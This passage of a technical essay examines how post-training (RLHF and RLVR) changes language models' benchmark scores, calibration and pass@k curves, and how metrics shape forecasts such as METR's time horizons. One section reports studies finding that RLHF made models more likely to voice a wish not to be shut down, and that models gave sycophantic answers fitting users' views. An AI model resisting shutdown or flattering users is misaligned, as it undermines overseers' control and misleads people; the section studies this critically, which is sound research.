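Although the averages are equal, scores on individual exams changed after RLHF, rising on 13 and falling on 15. Chemistry rose from 58% to 72%, while microeconomics fell from 90% to 77%. Much of this is probably noise, since many of the exams are short. The American maths contest AMC 12 has 25 questions, so its rise from 20% to 32% amounts to three more correct answers. RLHF may still have improved performance in some subjects and harmed it in others, but one run per exam isn't enough to tell.

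The result also covers a particular kind of post-training from 2023, before reinforcement learning on checkable problems became standard. It shows that tuning a model to give answers people prefer does not necessarily change how many exam questions it gets right.

The base model had some practice on tests, because OpenAI had mixed questions from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH into GPT-4's pre-training. The scores OpenAI published for "GPT-4" also come from two models. The tuned model produced the exam results in the main table, while the base model produced the 86.4% on MMLU and the other academic benchmark scores.

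### Calibration and the meaning of smooth metrics

OpenAI's other comparison, which tested calibration on a subset of MMLU, had a very different result. The team grouped answer options by the probability GPT-4 gave them and checked how often the options in each group were correct. The base model was well calibrated, so options it gave a probability of about 70% were right about 70% of the time. The post-trained model's calibration was significantly worse.

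The RLHF objective gives a reason to expect this. In pre-training, a model minimises its loss by making its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Reinforcement learning rewards it for producing answers that score well, whatever the frequencies. Leaving out the pre-training term, the probabilities that maximise the objective are proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

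Suppose the SFT model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores the first 0.1 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.02, a value that worked well for InstructGPT, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the first answer by $e^5$, or about 148, which raises its probability from 60% to above 99%. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's exact method, but this kind of training pushes a model towards confidence even where the evidence for an answer is weak.

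This affects the metrics central to the debate about emergence. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each get 70% of two-option questions right. The base model always gives its chosen option a probability of 0.70, so it is perfectly calibrated. The tuned model always gives its choice 0.95, so it is overconfident.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average probability of the correct option | 0.58 | 0.68 |
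| Brier score (squared gap on the correct option; lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Average loss on the correct option, in nats | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The base and fine-tuned models are equally good at picking answers. Fine-tuning raised the average probability of the correct option but worsened both the Brier score and the loss.

A curve of smooth scores from base models to a tuned one could therefore bend for reasons unrelated to ability. Two-step forecasts have the same weakness. If the conversion from loss to accuracy was learned from base models, a loss of 0.93, which is worse than an even guess, would give a forecast of chance accuracy. Exact match, edit distance and accuracy avoid this particular problem because they depend on the answer and not on the model's confidence.

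Rescaling might repair the smooth metrics. In the example, dividing the tuned model's log-odds by a constant of about 3.5 restores the base model's numbers exactly, so tuning has destroyed no information. But if post-training distorts confidence by different amounts on different questions, no single correction will work. It is safer to measure smooth metrics only within a family of base models or a family that had identical post-training.

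### Thousands of checkpoints

The broadest current comparison is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin and colleagues (February 2026). They used about 5,000 existing sets of results, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and evaluated more than 2,000 further models. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed, and treated it as the score that good post-training can reach. They measured how far official base models fell below that score.

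The gap between base and post-trained models was large on Level 5 of MATH, its hardest problems, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. It was relatively small on MMLU-Pro, BBH (hard tasks from BIG-Bench), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). This pattern held across the range of compute.

The team's interpretation is that base models already have the knowledge, while post-training improves reasoning and instruction following. But BBH and MuSR also test reasoning, and the gaps there were small. The sizes of the gaps fit better with how the leaderboard scored each test. It scored IFEval and MATH on text that the models wrote, and the other four tests on the probabilities of listed options. Base models do relatively badly when they have to write an answer in a required form, so part of the large gap may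 come from the format. Format is unlikely to explain the whole gap on MATH, because models improve a lot there by learning to work through a problem at length, which the scoring of the other four tests gave them no chance to do.

The comparison is also between one base model and the best of many tuned ones. If fine-tuning changed scores at random, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 10 tuned versions would still beat the base model by about 3 points, and the best of 600 by about 6. The leaderboard data include 633 models derived from Llama 3 8B, but only a dozen or so from some other base models.

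Zhang and Jin's team had good reason to limit this effect by using the top 2% of models instead of the single best. One derivative of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with a name starting with "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best derivatives reached 36% and 8%. The team did not investigate why, but a gap like this can come from training aimed at the benchmark or from leaked questions.

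#### Which scores rise more regularly with compute?

Base models trained with more compute quite often scored lower than models trained with less. The scores attainable after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. The team concludes that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts the base model's raw score.

This is plausible and fits the results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that giving models the same fine-tuning removed differences in how well their earlier training had prepared them for a test. Post-training could have the same effect without being designed to. But a statistic calculated from hundreds of models will be steadier than a score from one, so some of the extra regularity would appear even if post-training had no effect. A fairer test would use one tuned model per base model, all tuned with the same recipe.

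The line also moves over time, though on four of the six tests a line fitted to one period described the next period's models well, with the share of them below it within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. MATH was the clearest exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the team estimates that the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Post-training explains only part of these gains, because newer models of that size have usually also been trained on more and better text. Even so, a 2022 forecast of how well a 13-billion-parameter model could do in mathematics would have been badly wrong if it had assumed that training methods would stay the same.

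### Scores that leave zero after tuning

Plečko and colleagues found apparent emergence with no change in model size. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 94 tasks such as estimating how common diabetes is among people of a given age and income. The tuned version's average score matched or beat the base version's in every pair. After tuning, scores rose from zero on some tasks and fell on a few.

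Their scoring rule makes such moves easy to misread. With $D$ as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, the score on these yes-or-no tasks is

$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D}{D_0},\ 0\right)$$

where $D_0$ is the distance for an answer that uses no knowledge: either 50% for everyone, or whichever of 0% and 100% is nearer the national average. Every model that does worse than this gets zero. If $D_0$ is 0.40, a base model with a distance of 0.42 scores 0 and a tuned version with 0.36 scores 10. A model that improved from 0.80 to 0.42 would show no change at all, although it had learned far more. The move from zero therefore shows that tuning brought the model past a fixed standard, and says nothing about how far it came. This is the same effect that exact match has on long answers, with post-training in place of scale.

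Scores depended heavily on how the question was asked. Plečko and colleagues sometimes asked whether a certain kind of person had used marijuana, for example, and read the model's probabilities for yes and no. At other times they asked the model what percentage of such people had, with a list of ranges to choose from. In the main comparison, which used tuned models, the best average score was 17 out of 100 with the first method and 33 with the second. Overconfidence is a likely reason, though Plečko and colleagues did not test this. If "no" is a tuned model's top answer for a 16-year-old, the model may give it nearly all the probability, even if it could state a sensible percentage when asked for one.

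Neither method makes the models look knowledgeable. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both scored below 46 on the subset of tasks the team tested them on, and 46 is the score for always giving the national average for every group of people.

### Crossing model size with post-training

These comparisons all vary post-training at one size at a time or pool many sizes, but Merrill and colleagues varied post-training and size together. They had the base and "instruct" versions of Llama 3.1, with 70 and 405 billion parameters, forecast the same 100 artificial epidemics. Each model received 60 days of accelerating infections and continued the series for up to 210 days. In every epidemic, an intervention eventually made cases fall.

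They measured error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to numbers. The Brier score checks the probability that a forecast gave to passing one threshold, while CRPS adds up the squared errors over every possible threshold. These are the results for the furthest forecasts:

| Llama 3.1 | Median error, base | Median error, instruct | Epidemics on which the instruct version's error was at least 10 times larger |
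|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 405 billion parameters | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

Larger models and post-trained models made worse forecasts, and the two effects compounded. At 70 billion parameters, post-training left the typical forecast almost unchanged but made many of the others far worse. At 405 billion, it made the typical forecast much worse too. The models had apparently detected the exponential growth and continued it. On series that grew linearly, post-training raised the smaller model's median error by about a fifth and made no difference to the larger one's. The effect of post-training therefore depends on model size, which a study of only one size could have missed.

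The experiment can't show that RLHF is responsible. Meta's instruct models went through instruction tuning, preference training, safety measures and training on answer formats, and any of these steps could have caused the change. A study of RLHF alone would need checkpoints from immediately before and after it, but Meta did not release the intermediate versions.

The instruct models might also have forecast better if the prompt had been a question. Base models don't reliably follow a chat format, so Merrill and colleagues gave all four models only a string of numbers to continue, which is a more natural task for a base model than for one trained to converse. They cite an earlier result in the same direction, from Gruver and colleagues (2023), who found that a chat version of LLaMA-2 forecast less well than its base model. But the same doubt applies to that study, because it also gave the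 models plain numbers, using the method that Merrill and colleagues borrowed.

Their study also includes a case where changing the metric reversed the conclusion. They compared about 28 models from several companies on forecasts about a simulated strategy game. On the longest-range forecasts, more capable models did worse under CRPS, with a rank correlation of −0.42. On yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, scored with the Brier score, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.45. The correlation still changed sign when the team calculated both metrics from the same forecasts.

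For example, if a model puts a 10% probability on ten million cases and the true number is 2,000, that mistake adds roughly $0.1^2$ times ten million, or 100,000, to its CRPS. It doesn't affect the Brier score for the question "Will there be more than 1,000 cases?" Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that the choice of metric can make steady progress look sudden, and here it also determines whether performance improves or declines.

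### Behaviours that grew with RLHF

Post-training also changes what models say about themselves and how they treat the user's opinions. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic studied this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, using language models to write 154 sets of test questions. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters after different amounts of RLHF. In many questions, the model read a statement and answered whether it would say it.

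More RLHF made models more likely to express a wish not to be shut down, and it strengthened the political views they expressed on subjects such as gun rights and immigration. Sycophancy, or giving the answer that fits the user's stated views, increased with model size even in models without RLHF, and RLHF did not remove it.

The protocol matters even more here than on an exam, because these questions have no correct answer against which to score both kinds of model. When a tuned model answers that it would not want to be shut down, it is answering as the assistant character its developer trained it to play. A base model has no settled character, so its answer is a prediction of what the next speaker in the text would say. If such answers become more common after RLHF, the model may have acquired a consistent character without any change in its abilities. The answers are also weak evidence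 of how a model would act.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) later tried to replicate the sycophancy result on OpenAI's models in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*, and found little or no sycophancy in the base models and no increase with size. Two of OpenAI's tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were sycophantic. Sycophancy seemed to increase with scale in Anthropic's models, but in OpenAI's it appeared only after tuning. The difference could be due to the companies' pre-training data or the wording of the prompts, and the published results don't show which.

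## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or raise the success rate of existing ones?

Training on human preferences barely changed GPT-4's average exam score, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can multiply a model's mathematics score within a few hundred training steps. The increase looks like a new ability on a plot of ordinary accuracy, though it could also come from an existing ability that used to work only occasionally. A test that allows one attempt per problem can't distinguish between these explanations.

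Pass@k gives more information because it counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose that a base model solves each problem on a test in 2% of its attempts. One kind of training produces model A, which always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Another kind produces model B, which solves each problem in half of its attempts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 | pass@128 |
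|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 15% | 48% | 92% |
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 99.6% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

Ordinary accuracy jumps by the same amount for both trained models. But model A solves more problems than the base model only with up to 34 attempts per problem, and fewer from 35 onward. After training, it reliably solves half of the problems that the base model sometimes solved and can no longer solve the rest, while model B can still solve all of them. In the strictest sense, a new ability means solving a problem that the base model never could, and neither model does this. Sampling can't prove that a model has gained such an ability, because the base model's success rate may be too low to distinguish from zero.

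### Base models catch up with more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that real models often behave like model A. The study compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. On six maths benchmarks, the trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at pass@128. With enough attempts, the base models also overtook the trained ones on programming and on maths problems with pictures.

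The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
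| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in pass@1 on new problems came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than one point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on new problems rose by only 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. Narrowing may therefore result largely from training too long on the same problems. When Yue and colleagues compared six RLVR algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the new problems.

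Problems that only the trained model can solve are harder to find. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Pass@k can show when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. For example, a Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, beat its base model at every $k$.

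On this evidence, a jump in pass@1 after RLVR comes mostly from problems that the base model already solved sometimes. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no solved examples, and those models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers, so some of the gain probably came from just learning to answer in the required format.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains how training could turn a base model into something like model A. In GRPO, the algorithm used in most of these experiments, the model writes a group of attempts, often eight, at each problem. Training reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average reward. A solution that the model finds 1% of the time is missing from 92% of groups of eight, so training seldom reinforces it. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model more confident in general, and the rare solution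 can disappear before the model samples it often enough to learn from it.

Zhou tested this by keeping the model's probabilities close to the base model's during training, but only on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Averaged over three runs, pass@1 and the score with many attempts were both higher than with ordinary GRPO. At least part of the loss of solutions therefore comes from a flaw in the training procedure that developers can correct.

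### Guesses and flawed reasoning

With enough attempts, even a model that guesses at random will get some answers right. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The base model solved all of the problems when it had 8,192 attempts at each. Random guessing among 30 answers would score 3% with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and 99% with 128 attempts (pass@128).

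The answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues used 1,024 attempts per problem for their AIME curves, and with that many attempts, random guessing would solve 64% of the problems, or about 19 out of 30. The number of solved problems alone is therefore weak evidence about reasoning.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. Their best evidence against it comes from the programming results, because a program must pass a set of tests and guesswork almost never produces one that does. They also read the base model's solutions to problems it got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning. On AIME, they removed problems whose answers the model could guess without working through them, and found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge.

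Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different conclusion with a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained with RLVR. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 contest is the better test because it took place after the base model's training data ended.

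They also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, sound attempts will earn above-average rewards and training will make them more common. For example, if a quarter of attempts are sound, and sound attempts succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%, the average reward is 0.3. Sound attempts then average 0.6 above it and unsound ones 0.2 below. This is a reason to expect sound reasoning to become more frequent, but it doesn't show that the base model had none.

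Under the stricter metric, RLVR's advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the base model found valid solutions to most problems within a few tries, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva. The metric also relied on a model with 8 billion parameters to grade each solution several times. Wen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems, but if it wrongly rejected rare, clumsy but valid solutions, that would lower the base model's score most.

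Dragoi and colleagues propose counting the share of problems that a model solves at least some fixed proportion of the time. Averaged over five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training problems, the base model solved 1% of problems at least 80% of the time, and after GRPO it solved 12%. The measure is useful to anyone who needs dependable answers, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because nobody denies that RLVR makes models more reliable. Which model scores higher also depends on the threshold, just as it depends on $k$. In the invented example, the base model solves every problem if the required success rate is 2% and none if it is 3%.

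Given these objections, a jump in pass@1 may reflect a new ability even if the base and trained models' curves meet at large $k$. This would be the case if the base model guessed its rare correct answers and the trained model works them out. Checking whether the base model guessed requires reading its successful attempts.

### RLVR on an unfinished model

Most of these experiments start from finished base models whose training data outsiders can't inspect. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and applied RLVR to checkpoints from throughout that training. At a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens, RLVR raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. The base checkpoint was given eight solved examples in its prompt and the RLVR-trained one none, so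 the comparison didn't put the base checkpoint at a disadvantage.

However, the 18% comes from a favourable run. On checkpoints that had seen between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some random seeds led to no improvement. In one unfavourable run, pass@1 barely changed and pass@32 got worse, although the rewards during training looked almost the same as in the favourable run. Whether a jump appears at this stage therefore depends partly on chance, as it did for small networks learning addition.

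The order of training also mattered. Bansal and colleagues started from the same checkpoint and either applied RLVR directly or fine-tuned the model on written solutions first.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR directly on the checkpoint | Rises | Rises |
| SFT on the checkpoint | Rises | Rises substantially |
| RLVR after that SFT | Rises further | Falls slightly |

They conclude that RLVR itself can expand what a model does, and that the narrowing in earlier work comes from the SFT that preceded RLVR. They argue that a model already trained on solutions to the same questions has little left to discover, so RLVR only refines what it learned from SFT.

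That conclusion is too strong, because the maths models that Yue and colleagues tested had gone straight from pre-training to RLVR, and their curves still crossed. The number of attempts may explain the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, where model A in the invented example at the start is still slightly ahead of its base model. Pass@32 can also rise without any new ability. If RLVR raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10% on a problem the model could already solve, pass@32 rises from 3% to 97%.

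In the experiment, pass@1 rose whether RLVR came before or after SFT, but pass@32 rose in one order and fell in the other. A jump in pass@1 alone is therefore weak evidence of what happened to the rest of the model's answers. Many developers run SFT before RLVR, so a study of their finished models would be more likely to find narrowing.

SFT on a wider range of solutions did better than either. When Bansal and colleagues used an average of 23 solutions per problem instead of one, SFT alone beat direct RLVR, which trains the model on its own attempts, at pass@8 and pass@32.

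### Problems just beyond the base model's reach

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of their model's training data. They generated word problems about subjects such as animals in a zoo and measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations. They pre-trained a model with 100 million parameters on problems of 2 to 10 operations, then applied RLVR to problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. A program checked every step of each solution, so correct answers reached by guessing or through faulty steps did not count as successes.

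On problems as hard as those in pre-training, RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128, regardless of which problems were used for training. The model could already solve nearly all problems of this difficulty within 128 attempts. On harder problems, RLVR raised pass@128 by up to 42% when it used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally. The improvement extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. Training on problems that were already easy, or on ones with 17 to 20 operations, worked less well.

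Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about different problems. Standard maths benchmarks cover material that is common in pre-training, so large-$k$ comparisons on them leave little room for improvement. If reinforcement learning raises pass@1 on such a benchmark, the model has probably become more reliable at problems it could already solve. A new ability is more likely if the model improves on problems that pre-training did not cover, after training on slightly easier ones.

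Even a large jump in pass@128 can come from gradual improvement on steps that the model already knows, rather than from a new ability. Suppose that a model gets each step of an 18-step problem right 65% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in 2,300 attempts, and its pass@128 is 5%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 80%, its pass@128 rises to 90%, because errors compound across steps as they do under exact match.

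In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a model on many problems about one kind of story but only simple two-operation problems about another. When the latter made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, RLVR on both kinds did not transfer the skills to the second kind. When they made up 1%, RLVR transferred the skills even to problems with 20 operations. A jump in performance after RLVR could therefore depend on a small amount of pre-training data that benchmark scores had not revealed.

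### Component skills and complete solutions

If new abilities are combinations of old skills, testing those skills might predict what RLVR will achieve. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught models individual functions and then used RLVR to teach them to apply one function to the result of another. The models learned combinations they had not seen before. The skill of combining functions also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic functions. Next-token training on the same data had neither effect.

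Other experiments suggest that a model learns to combine skills only if it practises combining them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of maths problems, RLVR often brought models above 69% on each of two skills, yet they usually failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not improve performance on combined tasks.

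Sometimes a model's score jumps because the model gets better at choosing among methods it already has. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained three versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles. One version worked forwards, one worked backwards, and one used either method at random. Each method suits one of the two kinds of puzzle. All three versions scored about 80% before RLVR. On harder puzzles, RLVR raised the version with both methods to at least 95%, because it learned when to use each one. The other two levelled off at about 60% and 50%, so the scores before RLVR did not predict how much each version could improve. The team saw no new methods appear.

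Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tried to predict the outcome of RLVR from two measurements of the model beforehand. One is how reliably it carries out each component skill when asked for that skill alone. The other is how often it produces a complete correct solution in many attempts. Qu used two simple operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, going back to zero after nine. The test problems required two to four operations, including both F and G. These are the results for Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters:

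| Training before RLVR | Accuracy on F alone / G alone | pass@1, before → after RLVR | pass@64, before → after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100% / 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 100% / 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately, then 100 combined examples | 100% / 100% | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| F and G separately, then 300 combined examples | 100% / 100% | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
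| F only, then 300 combined examples | 97% / 0% | 0.3% → 17% | 3% → 38% |

Scores on component skills were a weak predictor of gains from RLVR. The model that had mastered both operations separately gained nothing, because it never produced a complete solution to reward. With 100 combined examples, its component scores were the same, but RLVR added 39 points at pass@1. In the last row, the model failed almost every test of G alone but still improved, because it could use G inside a longer solution. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring component skills improves predictions once the rate of complete solutions is known.

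The rate of complete solutions predicted the outcome of RLVR better, though not perfectly. Google's 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had also learned F and G separately, but before RLVR it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. RLVR still raised its pass@1 to 48%, because the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once. A jump in pass@1 from zero can therefore start from successes too rare to show up in an ordinary test.

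When the base model has no successes, outside help can supply them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes using a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, followed by RLVR. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Some of the new ability then comes from the teacher, as when a model learns from another model's solutions.

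But a teacher isn't always necessary. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a model pre-trained on simple rules for rewriting symbols learned to combine them when rewarded only for correct final answers. It solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Because the researchers knew the entire pre-training distribution and could check every step, this is stronger evidence that the model learned new combinations than a score on a public maths benchmark would be.

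### How RLVR could create a jump between model sizes

Because RLVR depends on rare successes, it could turn gradual progress between base models into a sudden rise in success rates after training. Suppose there are four models of increasing size, each ten times as likely as the last to solve a typical problem in a single attempt. During RLVR, each model makes 80 attempts at every problem, eight on each of ten passes. For simplicity, assume that a model learns to solve a problem reliably if it succeeds at least once, and otherwise never learns.

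| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, pass@1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| After RLVR, pass@1 | 0.8% | 8% | 55% | above 99.9% |
| Base model, pass@1,000 | 10% | 63% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

After RLVR, the score jumps from 8% to 55% between the second and third models, even though the base models' success rates grew steadily. In real training, success on one problem can also help with others, as with Gemma's six solved problems, which could make the jump steeper. Someone who had measured the base models at pass@1,000 would have expected the jump. Among real models, Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before RLVR generally had higher pass@k afterwards.

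Their results also suggest that size may not be the main cause of such a jump. On the harder problems of MATH, a model with 4 billion parameters gained no more from RLVR than one with 1 billion, though its scores were higher both before and after. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training substantially increased its gain. If two models of different sizes differ sharply after RLVR, the cause could therefore be their pre-training data.

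## What smooth and abrupt measures mean for forecasts of AI progress

Developers can forecast a planned model's performance from its compute, but most public forecasts of AI progress are made by plotting some measure of ability against release dates and extending the trend. Scale, training data, post-training and other factors all change between models, so such a plot can't show what caused a rise. It may still show when the next rise is likely, but that estimate depends heavily on the measure, because the same progress can look steady on one measure and abrupt on another.

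### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced one of the most widely used measures in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It expresses a task's difficulty as the time a human expert needs to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR hires professionals and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent attempts every task six times.

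METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. The curve has the form

$$\text{success}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta$ at 1 and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, scores on tasks that take a person four hours would develop like this:

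| Months | Time horizon $h$ | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 1.5% |
| 7 | 15 minutes | 6% |
| 14 | 1 hour | 20% |
| 22 | 4 hours | 50% |
| 29 | 16 hours | 80% |
| 36 | 64 hours | 94% |

Although the horizon grows at the same rate throughout, the score on a benchmark of four-hour tasks stays below 20% for 14 months, then rises to 80% in the next 14. Someone who tested one model a year could record scores of 20% and then 72%.

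A different mix of tasks would hide the leap. If half the tasks took 15 minutes and half took 64 hours, increasing the horizon from one hour to 16 hours would raise the score only from 41% to 59%.

With $\beta$ at 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's 2025 paper found a ratio of about a fifth, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. If agents had a constant chance of a fatal error per minute of human work, the ratio would be about a third. Success therefore falls more gently with task length than it would if errors only compounded, probably in part because tasks of equal length differ in other ways. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

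The 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week. Going from 40-hour tasks to 2,000-hour ones, roughly a working year, would take about 20 months at the newer rate and about 40 months at the older one.

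The estimated trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) adopted a larger task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models make the trend steeper.

### A forecast overtaken in seven weeks

On January 14, 2026, the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. That day, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. METR then estimated the horizon of the next version, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By March 5, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated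 AI capabilities (again)*).

No measured horizon had reached 24 hours yet, so the forecast had not strictly failed, but ten months remained. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach 32 hours by December if it doubled every seven months and 82 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. The starting point was just as uncertain, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end with slow doubling gives 14 hours in December, and the high end with fast doubling gives about 450.

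The interval was wide because the suite had run short of hard tasks. It contained 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, a success rate $s$ on tasks of length $t$ implies a horizon of

$$h = t\,\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The time horizon has no ceiling in theory, but measuring it still requires tasks that models fail. On eight-hour tasks, a success rate between 45% and 55% implies a horizon between 6.5 and 9.8 hours, while an equally wide range of 85% to 95% implies one between 45 and 152 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the expanded suite nearly saturated, and METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

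Cotra, who now works at METR, also suspects the concept breaks down for very long tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the work. Many software projects that take months may likewise be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If they all were, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, so a small improvement in agents would increase the horizon sharply. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

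### Tasks that a program can't score

A program can usually check whether an agent succeeded at METR's tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be checked this way. The trend may therefore describe the kind of work where models are improving fastest. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse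 than people.

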